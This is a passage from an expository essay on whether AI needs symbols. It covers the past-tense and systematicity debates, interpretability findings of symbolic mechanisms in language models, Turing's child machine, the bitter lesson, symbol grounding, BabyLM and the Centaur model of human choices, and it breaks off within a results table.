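The network used one set of weights for both regular and irregular verbs, and for a time it made errors like "comed". It showed that behaviour can look rule-governed without a written rule behind it.

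In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long attack on the network. They estimated that it ranked the right past tense highest for only about 67 per cent of English verbs. It produced blends such as "ated", which children hardly ever say, and gave regular verbs irregular past tenses, such as "pang" for "ping". Its way of coding sounds gave identical codes to two different words of Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight"), while "slit" and "silt" had no groups of sounds in common. It could learn to reverse words, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as it learned real grammar, although no human language forms words that way. It copied the children's period of errors only because Rumelhart and McClelland had trained it on irregular verbs first and then suddenly added a large number of regular ones. The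 mix of verbs that children hear does not change like that.

Pinker and Prince proposed that people have two systems for forming the past tense, a rule that adds "-ed" and a memory for exceptions. Their criticism of neural networks persuaded many linguists that such networks in general were a poor model of language. But most of their examples were faults of one small network that encoded words clumsily.

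Kirov and Cotterell tested this by training a modern network on about 80 per cent of 4,039 verbs. The network read each verb one sound at a time and wrote its past tense the same way, so it needed neither the groups of three nor the hand-made lists. They compared it with a program that discovers rules from examples, in line with Pinker and Prince's ideas.

| | Irregular verbs it had trained on | New regular verbs | New irregular verbs |
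|---|---|---|---|
| Modern network | 97.6% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Program that discovers rules | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The network's low score on new irregular verbs is reasonable, because nobody who meets "throw" for the first time can know that its past tense is "threw", and "throwed" is the sensible guess. All its mistakes on irregular verbs were of this kind, and it produced no blends like "ated". It also got a few irregulars right by analogy, such as "slung" after learning "flung" and "clung". During training, it switched back and forth between "clinged" and "clung" before settling on "clung", as children do with some verbs, although its training material never changed. It did not go through one general period of errors.

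The results are less clear on whether people use the same method. Kirov and Cotterell compared the network with 24 people who had made up past tenses for invented verbs such as "rife". The network's preferences matched people's slightly better than the rule program's did, with correlations of 0.48 against 0.35 for regular forms and 0.45 against 0.36 for irregular ones. But when Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater trained the same kind of network repeatedly in *Are we there yet?* (2019), the match varied from run to run. When they treated each run as a separate person and combined the results, the network fitted people worse than an older rule-based model.

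Pinker and Prince were wrong to think that networks could not learn the past tense, but nobody has shown that people learn it the way networks do. Kirov and Cotterell also deliberately left open whether their network had learned anything that deserves to be called a rule.

### John loves Mary

Also in 1988, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made an argument that did not depend on any particular network's mistakes. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this property systematicity.

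The symbolic account explains this easily. If the thought is a structure such as (LOVES JOHN MARY), a mind that can build it already has all the parts it needs for (LOVES MARY JOHN). A network could learn to handle one sentence and not the other, so people who think the mind is a network have to explain why human minds never turn out like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that if a network were systematic, that would be because it was running a symbol system. The network would then describe the mind's hardware and would not be an alternative to the symbolic account.

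Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, identify two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The first is that specialised networks can be more systematic than they allowed, and the second is that people are less systematic than they claimed. Wason's card task gives the second reply some support, because people who can apply a rule about beer and age often fail with a rule of the same form about letters and numbers. But people can have a thought without reasoning well about it.

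The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out in detail how a network could be systematic. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain his method, which he called the tensor product representation. Suppose that a network represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Smolensky's solution was to give each role its own numbers as well, say (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved one. The network multiplies every number for a person by every number for that person's role, which gives a small grid, and then adds the grids. "John loves Mary" becomes

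$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

while "Mary loves John" comes out as a different grid, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). To find out who the lover is in the first grid, the network multiplies each row by the lover's numbers, adds, and halves the result. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John. No cell of the grid stands for John alone, so the representation is distributed. Yet a network that can encode one of the two sentences in this way can encode the other.

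Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that this is just a symbol system written in numbers. Smolensky answered that real networks would only approximate such a system, and that the differences would matter for explaining how people think. A more serious weakness was that he had designed the representation himself, so he had shown that a network could be systematic, but not that training would make it so.

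### Teaching networks to combine

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018. They trained networks to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. When the commands left out of training were chosen at random, the best network got 99.8 per cent of them right. They then trained networks on many combinations of the other verbs, but on "jump" only by itself. On new commands such as "jump twice", which a person who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can follow without further training, the best network got 1.2 per cent right. When commands required more actions than any in training, the best score was about 21 per cent. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was therefore still justified thirty years later, at least for ordinary networks with ordinary training.

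In 2023 Lake and Baroni changed the training instead of the design. They trained a network on a long series of small made-up languages. In each one it saw a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations, so it practised combining things it had only just learned. Griffiths and colleagues call this meta-learning. Lake and Baroni tested 25 people on a similar task, in which some nonsense words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as "repeat three times". About 81 per cent of the people's answers were correct, against about 82 per cent of the network's. The network also made similar mistakes, but this is weak evidence because Lake and Baroni had included typical human errors in its training. The network still failed when the answers had to be longer than those it had practised.

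Large language models get much of this practice from ordinary text. According to Griffiths and colleagues, about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Later models can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training text. They are still sensitive to details that should not matter, such as capital letters and misspellings, but Griffiths and colleagues think the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever.

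### The language of thought returns

While networks were improving, some philosophers argued that the case for symbols in the human mind had become stronger. Fodor had proposed in 1975 that people think in an inner "language of thought". Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum revived the idea in a 2023 article, *The Best Game in Town*, which listed six features of a language-like representation. It has separate parts, and each part stays the same when its role changes. It applies predicates to things, as in "the cup is red", and it can contain logical words such as "not" and "or". It can be used in many kinds of inference, and its concepts are abstract rather than tied to one sense. They argued that these features tend to occur together, and that signs of them appear in how adults see objects and make quick judgements, and in how infants and animals reason.

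Evidence from infants and animals matters because they have not learned logic at school. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to strings of syllables with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga". They then heard strings of new syllables, and paid more attention to those with the pattern ABB. They could not have done this by remembering syllables. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule about A and B that holds whatever syllables fill those places.

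Griffiths and colleagues reply that this style of argument no longer works. It infers symbols from behaviour that only a symbol system was thought able to produce, and neural networks now behave in many of the same ways. The behaviour alone is indeed no longer decisive, but it is not evidence against inner symbols either, because the networks might have them too. Researchers have to examine the networks' internal workings to find out.

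### Looking for symbols inside language models

People who say that symbols were the wrong representation may mean that thought contains no symbols, that symbols describe it only approximately, or that people learn their symbols rather than being born with them. Each of these could be true of a language model without being true of a person, but the inner workings of a model are much easier to examine than those of a brain.

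Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a model called Llama 3 almost the same task that Marcus had given to infants. The model saw two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of randomly chosen words, followed by an incomplete third example, and completed it correctly 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found three groups, which worked in sequence:

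1. Heads in the early layers compared the words in each example and marked the last word as an A or a B.
2. Heads in the middle layers worked out from these marks whether an A or a B should come next.
3. Heads in the later layers looked up which word was playing that part in the third example, and produced it.

To test whether the marks controlled the answer, the researchers took the output of the early heads from an ABB problem and inserted it into an ABA problem that ended its examples with the same words. This pushed the model towards the ABB answer. As they disabled the heads that mattered most, the probability of a correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were disabled. The model's last step closely resembles an ordinary program looking up the value of a variable.

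McCoy and colleagues looked for Smolensky's grids in seven language models and found close approximations in all of them. In one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, they replaced the internal representation of each problem with one calculated from a tensor-product formula. On each of six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, the model's average score stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal one. They could also edit single parts of a representation. When they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 inside the model, it answered −34 instead of −14. When they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in a sentence, it behaved as if it had read the new sentence. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90 per cent of the time.

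These experiments make it hard to argue that a system as capable as a language model does not use symbols. However, the tasks were simple, and McCoy and colleagues had to decide beforehand which roles to look for. The experiments also do not show that brains work the same way, and McCoy and colleagues say that showing this would require similar tests on brain recordings.

The idea that symbols are only approximate fits the evidence better. In Llama 3, the marks for A and B still carried some information about the particular words, which a true variable would not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like the people who took Wason's test, reason better about some subjects than others. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's internal state at the full stop. It reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences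 exactly from the model's real state, but 96 per cent from a tidied-up version that followed Smolensky's formula. The model's representation therefore seems to be a noisy copy of a symbolic one.

Some researchers conclude that symbols describe thinking more than they take part in it. *Whither symbols* uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps it takes to solve it. Griffiths and colleagues argue that grammar and logic describe many of the problems people solve, but that brains solve them by methods closer to those of neural networks. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) goes further and treats symbols mainly as tools for communication, which people also use to describe their own thinking to themselves. This view is hard to reconcile with the finding that changing the marks in Llama 3 changed its answer, because a description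 that played no part in the process could not have that effect.

If human symbols are approximate too, that would explain why symbolic AI succeeded at some tasks and failed at others. Exact rules work well for letter puzzles, where the approximation hardly matters, but badly for categories with blurred boundaries, such as disease. The founders of symbolic AI would then have been right to look for symbols but wrong to treat them as exact.

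Symbols may not have to be built in. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They altered each network's internal mark for A to resemble the mark for B, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer changed to match. The answer almost never changed with 200 training examples but always did with 100,000. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, it changed 5 per cent of the time, but teaching the network ten patterns instead of two raised this to 95 per cent. The network's design mattered much less, and even a simple network with no attention heads reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

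Li and Webb attribute this to varied training, which makes shortcuts useless. In one experiment, they trained networks on examples in which each word always played the same part, either A or B. The networks passed ordinary tests, but changing the marks had almost no effect, and those with a small vocabulary failed when the words swapped parts. They had learned about the words rather than the pattern. Li and Webb's small networks developed only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues had found in Llama 3, so the experiment explains only part of how a large model gets its symbols.

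This result supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that systematic thinking requires something like symbols, but not the idea that people have to build them in. Goel argues in *Looking back, looking ahead* that symbolic AI was committed to using prior knowledge in reasoning, not to symbols as such. By that standard, a network that works out its own symbols from examples does little to vindicate symbolic AI.

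It is less certain that people learn symbols in this way. A language model reads trillions of words, whereas Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters between 10 million and 100 million. Networks trained on the amount of language a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow that people may be born with some predisposition towards symbols, which would help explain how Marcus's seven-month-olds picked up a pattern in two minutes.

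## Was learning from experience the missing ingredient?

The symbols that researchers found inside language models came from training, not from programmers. So symbolic AI may have gone wrong less in using symbols than in how its programs got their knowledge. People learn most of what they know, but someone had to write nearly all of a symbolic program's knowledge. "Learning from experience" can mean learning from plenty of data, or learning by living in the world with a body and handling objects. A program trained only on text may have a great deal of data, but it has no experience of living in the world.

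### Turing's child machine

The proposal to educate a machine is older than symbolic AI. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working for fifty years would therefore produce

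$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion digits}$$

which is just enough, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is 3,000 person-years, half as much again as people later spent on Cyc. Turing thought a quicker method was desirable.

Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He reasoned that an adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that people would have to write only the mechanism. They would not get it right at once, so they would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Evolution works in a similar way, but an experimenter who can see the cause of a weakness does not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

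Turing proposed to teach the child machine partly by reward and punishment. A reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what it just did, and a punishment makes it less likely. He saw that this would be very slow on its own, because each signal carries so little information. Suppose a pupil has to discover a 200-word poem by asking yes-or-no questions, and each word comes from a vocabulary of about 1,000. Each word takes about ten answers, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so the poem takes about 2,000. The teacher therefore also needs a way to tell the pupil things directly. Turing suggested a symbolic language, and he was open to building a complete system of logic into the machine.

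Symbolic programs could learn, but only by recombining symbols and operations that people had given them. The Logic Theorist kept the theorems it proved, and Soar turns the results of its searches into new rules. A language model starts with almost no built-in knowledge of its subject matter and must learn from text which distinctions are worth making.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for learning over hand-written knowledge is a short essay by a pioneer of learning by reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that he thinks AI researchers have repeated for seventy years. They build what they know into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a rival method that can make use of far more computing power overtakes them. He gives these examples, among others:

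- In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. Massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and they protested that people do not play that way.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. Programs succeeded about twenty years after chess, when they combined search with learning from games they had played against themselves.
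- In speech recognition, some entrants in a competition in the 1970s relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models and much more computation, and the statistical methods won. Neural networks later took the same approach further.

These examples do not all support learning. Deep Blue learned very little. It won by search, a standard method in symbolic AI, and people had written much of the scoring it used to judge positions. Speech recognition is a much clearer case for learning. In Go, AlphaGo began by studying human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules and beat that version by 100 games to none. Both programs also searched. Sutton's lesson is about methods that keep improving with more computing, and he names two, search and learning.

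Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple accounts of space, objects or other agents. He thinks this complexity comes from the outside world, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering it. This is close to Turing's notebook, which has little mechanism and a lot of writing. But the history of engineering is weak evidence about what minds contain. Nobody wrote down an adequate theory in time, but a compact one may still exist. Some of what networks learn is also simpler than Sutton implies. McCoy and colleagues found that a simple formula could stand in for a language model's internal state on several tasks.

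The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that people were still building in knowledge, but in a different place. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard kind for recognising images. Its designers know that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in a picture, so they make the network apply the same few weights at every position. A filter that looks at a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, however large the picture is. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million weights. People also choose and label the training pictures. Brooks added that these networks still lacked some human abilities, such as judging an object's real colour in any light. One network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, although stop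 signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Brooks was right that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, but the knowledge people build in has become much more general. Researchers now use much the same network design for text, pictures and sound, and choosing that design is very different from writing down that stop signs are red. He also expected the cost of computing to hold the approach back. Individual chips improved more slowly, but companies kept expanding their training runs by designing special chips and buying huge numbers of them. Brooks also objected that a network needs millions or billions of examples where a person may need only a handful, and more computing does not answer that objection.

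### Cheap computers and expensive people

The falling price of computing relative to human labour could also explain this history. Making a program cope with the real world takes a great deal of work, because there is nearly always a rarer complication that it can't yet handle. People can do this work by writing rules and entering facts, or machines can do it by adjusting weights. In the 1980s computing was so expensive that human labour was the better buy, and hand-built systems were often the best available. Computing then became exponentially cheaper, while human labour did not. Hand-built systems also get harder to extend as they grow, because each new rule can interfere with the old ones, whereas large neural networks turned out to be easier to train well than small ones.

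This explains well why engineers changed their methods. It is less convincing as an account of everything symbolic AI lacked, because it assumes that people and machines could do the same work, differing only in cost. People can write down only what they can put into words. More money would have added more assertions to Cyc, but probably no amount would have produced rules for recognising a friend's face.

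A simpler explanation is that the early machines were too weak for any approach to work. OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3. The computer that ran the Logic Theorist would have needed more than 600 billion years to do that many. Turing thought speed was probably not an obstacle, because parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times as fast as neurons. But a processor a thousand times as fast as a neuron can at best do the work of about a thousand neurons, and a brain has some 86 billion working at once.

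Neural networks also stalled for lack of computing power. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a photo-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. They trained a convolutional network with backpropagation, a combination that dated from the 1980s. They had improved it somewhat, but they also had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics chips that could train the network in under a week.

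Symbolic AI and neural networks both disappointed people while computers were slow, so their early results are weaker evidence of which approach was right than their later ones. Neural networks improved enormously with more computing power and data, but Cyc did not. It ran on modern computers for years, and its general method of proof was still too slow to be useful. Faster hardware does little for a search that grows exponentially. So computing power was necessary, but symbolic AI also lacked something else.

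### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Some philosophers and roboticists thought that symbolic programs lacked something that more data would not supply. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book for answering one string of characters with another. People outside take the exchange for a conversation in Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into the grounding problem for symbolic AI, which is how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, rather than meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

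Harnad's example, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells it, is a system that has to learn Chinese using just a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. It looks up each word and finds only more Chinese words to look up, so it never gets off the "merry-go-round". *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) concludes that a learner must get the meaning of at least some words in another way, probably through the senses and action.

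A learner does not need to get every word that way. Suppose that someone who already knows the other words in these definitions has to learn five new ones:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| horse | big animal that has foals |
| foal | small horse |
| zebra | horse with stripes |

"Big" and "small" define each other, and so do "horse" and "foal". But if somebody shows the learner some horses and some small things, the learner can use the dictionary to find out that "big" means not small, that a foal is a small horse, and that a zebra is a horse with stripes, without ever having seen a zebra. Two words out of five are enough here. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how large this starting vocabulary has to be for a real dictionary.

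Harnad proposed a hybrid system. A basic symbol such as "horse" would get its meaning from sensory images of horses and from detectors for the features that all horses share. A neural network could learn the detectors, and ordinary symbolic rules would then combine the basic symbols. Unlike Searle, Harnad criticized only symbolic AI.

Lack of grounding is a fair objection to the claim that symbolic programs understood what they were doing, but it explains less about why they performed badly. MYCIN prescribed well even though its symbol for fever had no connection to warm foreheads, because doctors supplied that connection. The lack of grounding became a practical problem only when there was nobody to supply it, as with a robot that has to find a cup by itself.

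### Robots without a central model

In the 1980s Brooks was building robots at MIT. Earlier robots had typically used their sensors to update a central description of the world, then used that description to plan their actions before moving. Brooks left out the central description and built each robot from layers of simple behaviours, each with its own path from sensors to motors. The lowest layer might keep the robot from bumping into things, another might make it wander, and a third might send it towards distant places. Each layer worked without the ones above it, and a higher layer could override a lower one.

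One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its parts coordinated their actions largely by sensing the world. The arm started reaching when it sensed that the wheels had stopped, not when it received a message that the robot had arrived at a can. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking does not have to work out what its last action left unchanged, so it avoids much of the frame problem.

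Critics took Brooks to mean that robots should represent nothing at all. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history with the same title as his 1991 paper, quotes his rejection of this reading. He objected to traditional AI's schemes of representation and to explicit goals, but he allowed "partial models of the world". *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that this required robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments in it cost less. AI agents that write programs and use websites now work in such environments.

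Brooks's robots were good evidence that insect-like behaviour does not need a central model, but much weaker evidence about human thinking. People can think about things they cannot currently perceive, as when they plan a holiday in a country they have never seen. Brooks expected higher abilities to develop eventually from a foundation of perception and movement, but computers learned to discuss holidays from text before that happened.

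### Truth as a summary of evidence

The computer scientist Pei Wang thought that a symbolic program could have experience without a body. He designed his reasoning program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), on the assumption that it would never have enough knowledge or time. In standard logic, a symbol gets its meaning from the object it stands for, and a statement is true if it matches the facts. In *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, Wang (2004) objected that these definitions help an outside observer interpret the symbols but don't help the program, because it cannot compare a statement with the world independently of its own experience.

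In NARS a statement's truth value therefore consists of two numbers that summarise the program's evidence. If $w$ is the total number of pieces of evidence and $w^+$ the number that support the statement, then

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

The frequency $f$ is the share of the evidence that is favourable. The confidence $c$ measures the evidence so far against a fixed amount $k$ of future evidence, usually 1, and indicates how much new evidence could still change the frequency.

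Suppose the program has evidence about three ravens, all of them black. Then "ravens are black" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 3/4. A separate source reports seven more ravens, six of them black, which gives a frequency of 6/7 and a confidence of 7/8. When the program combines the two bodies of evidence, nine ravens out of ten are black, so the frequency falls from 1 to 0.9 while the confidence rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. The program combines bodies of evidence this way only if they come from different parts of its experience, a safeguard that MYCIN's formula lacked.

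NARS can also use the two numbers to make guesses that are invalid in standard logic. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" it concludes that birds are black, with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 1/2, because it has one piece of evidence. If it then learns that swans are birds and are not black, the frequency drops to 1/2 and the confidence rises to 2/3.

Wang's *A Show of Two Semantics* illustrates the matching view of meaning with a flower in a pot. In standard logic, the symbol "flower" gets its meaning from that flower, whereas in NARS it gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols, such as "plant" and "blossom". Wang answered the objection that this is Harnad's merry-go-round by saying that the relations are not definitions. They come from the program's dealings with its environment, and new evidence can change them. He accepted that "bird" may never mean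 the same to NARS as to a person, but thought that it still means something.

NARS uses symbols and learns from experience, so evidence that programs need to learn is not automatically evidence against symbols. But in 2004 NARS received its experience as sentences in a formal language, in which somebody had already divided the world into ravens and black things. Dreyfus thought that making such divisions was most of the problem. The confidence formula also depends on the amount of evidence but not on how representative it is, so ten ravens from one zoo count as much as ten from ten countries. Wang's theory does not require a body, but NARS has never come close to the abilities of language models.

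### What text leaves out

Early language models were an unplanned test of both kinds of experience, because they had an enormous amount of text and no contact with anything else. They used language sensibly anyway, so bodily experience is not essential to doing that. The dictionary argument shows that definitions alone cannot attach a word to a thing, but the way people use millions of words together contains a great deal of information about things, and a model can use that information without ever having seen a horse.

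This has led some philosophers to treat grounding as a matter of degree. In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) consider the instruction "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". They ask, among other things, whether a system connects the words to the right mug, whether it still does so if the light changes or somebody misspells a word, and whether it learned the connection because doing so helped it succeed at such tasks. They judge that models trained only on text are partly grounded. Such a model reflects how people use "mug" and "left of", but its training never depended on picking up the right mug.

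Psychologists have measured which parts of people's concepts a language model can learn from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales people had already used. Seven scales concerned general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smell, and five concerned movement of different parts of the body. The researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another.

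| Model | Trained on | General features (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is the count of scales on which a model passed this check. The two text-only models never passed it for the senses or movement. GPT-4's largest gains over GPT-3.5 were on the scales most closely tied to vision, which suggests that the images helped, although the two models also differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be hardest because people seldom describe it.

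Some of the gap is easy to close. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. They then measured how closely the model agreed with people about which words are similar in how we sense and act on what they refer to. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's agreement with people about movement improved too. A few thousand ratings cannot replace a body, so the model had probably already learned some of this from text but not used it when rating words. But training on similar material in question-and-answer form hardly improved its ratings, so the extra training may have taught it a particular task more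 than a better understanding of touch and taste.

Newer models are much better at rating words but still use their concepts differently from people. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models. On ratings, the best model's correlation with people was only about 0.1 below the correlation between groups of people. They also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into sensations and actions, feelings, social matters and verbal associations. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above about 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. That figure compares averages, so an individual person would score lower, but this can't explain much of such a large gap. The models gave too many verbal associations and mentioned feelings too seldom, though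 they seem to have learned that justice involves feelings. Larger models did not reliably do better.

Text is itself a record of bodily experience, because people with bodies wrote it, and it may be that somebody had to have that experience. But people with bodies also wrote Cyc's assertions, so if second-hand experience was enough for language models, the lack of a body cannot be the main reason Cyc failed. The larger difference is that Cyc had only the assertions people had distilled for it, while language models had trillions of words of ordinary writing and a method of learning from them. Machines may still need first-hand experience to go beyond what people have written, as Sutton and David Silver now argue.

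### A child's words and a model's

The amount of text that language models need is also the best reason to doubt that they learn as people do. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, a person might encounter about 100 million words in their first 13 years, or some 21,000 a day. Many current models train on trillions of words (Wilcox et al., 2025). Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many as a person might encounter by age 13.

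In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want more efficient training methods, and also models similar enough to people that experiments on them might tell us something about human learning. Many of the tests concern grammar. For example, a model might pass by giving "the keys to the cabinet are missing" a higher probability than "the keys to the cabinet is missing".

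On the BabyLM contest's tests, the 2023 winners outscored models trained on trillions of words. The amount of language a child hears therefore contains enough information for a network to learn a good deal of grammar without built-in rules. But some entrants had trained their networks on the same text hundreds of times, and no child hears every sentence that often. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the later rules, which allow only ten passes through the text but unlimited computing. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category learned by filling in hidden words, and it adjusted which words it hid as training went on. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier et al., 2025) reports that some 2025 entries beat the best methods of earlier years, and that using more computing did not always bring a higher score. *BabyLM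 Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell et al., 2026) describes a category added for 2026, for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

Besides knowing grammar, a thirteen-year-old can follow a plot, plan a trip and explain a joke. No network trained on 100 million words comes close to doing all of that. Children also have much more than words to learn from. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much this extra input could help, using video from a camera that one child wore on the head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. They trained a network to give similar internal representations to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different ones to frames and words that did not go together.

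They then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. With pictures of unfamiliar examples on a plain background, it scored about 35 per cent. Harnad had wanted a network to connect basic words to what a learner sees, and this one did so for a couple of dozen words without any built-in knowledge of objects or language. It still fell far short of a two-year-old. The network also received transcribed words instead of sound, and it could not point at anything or ask what it was.

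Nobody knows why people need so much less language than language models do. Brooks's comparison, that people learn from a handful of examples, is not quite fair, because an adult who does this has decades of experience, and a trained language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples. The puzzle is how children, who start without that experience, learn a language from so few words. Sights and sounds may help, but people born blind learn to talk about colours much as sighted people do. Turing mentioned Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later learned language through words that her teacher spelled into her hand. He concluded that a pupil can learn without sight as long as pupil and teacher can communicate in both directions. Children get answers to their questions and see the results of their actions, unlike Vong's network or a model trained only on text.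 They may also have a better learning rule than backpropagation, or a brain that evolution has prepared for the task.

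## Do neural networks explain human thinking better?

Neural networks learn from far more words than any child hears, but they might still be good models of how adults think. Newell wanted a single program that behaved as people do across many tasks and whose known workings explained that behaviour. In 2025 a team led by Marcel Binz of the research centre Helmholtz Munich published a neural network that predicts people's choices across 160 psychological experiments. It usually predicts them better than models that psychologists designed for one kind of experiment, but researchers disagree about whether it explains anything.

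### How Centaur works

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe a network called Centaur. They started with results from experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as plain text. A typical text gives the instructions for a game with two slot machines, then lists which machine the person chose in each round and what it paid. They called the collection of texts Psych-101.

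They then gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 extra training, known as fine-tuning, to predict the choices in these texts. They kept Llama's 70 billion weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of that number. Training took about five days on a single processor.

Binz and his colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the people and tested it on the rest. For each choice, they recorded the probability $p$ that Centaur had given to what the person did, and averaged $-\ln p$ over all the choices. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64 per cent. The table gives their main results in this form. Researchers had designed the older models for each kind of task.

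| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A game with three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |

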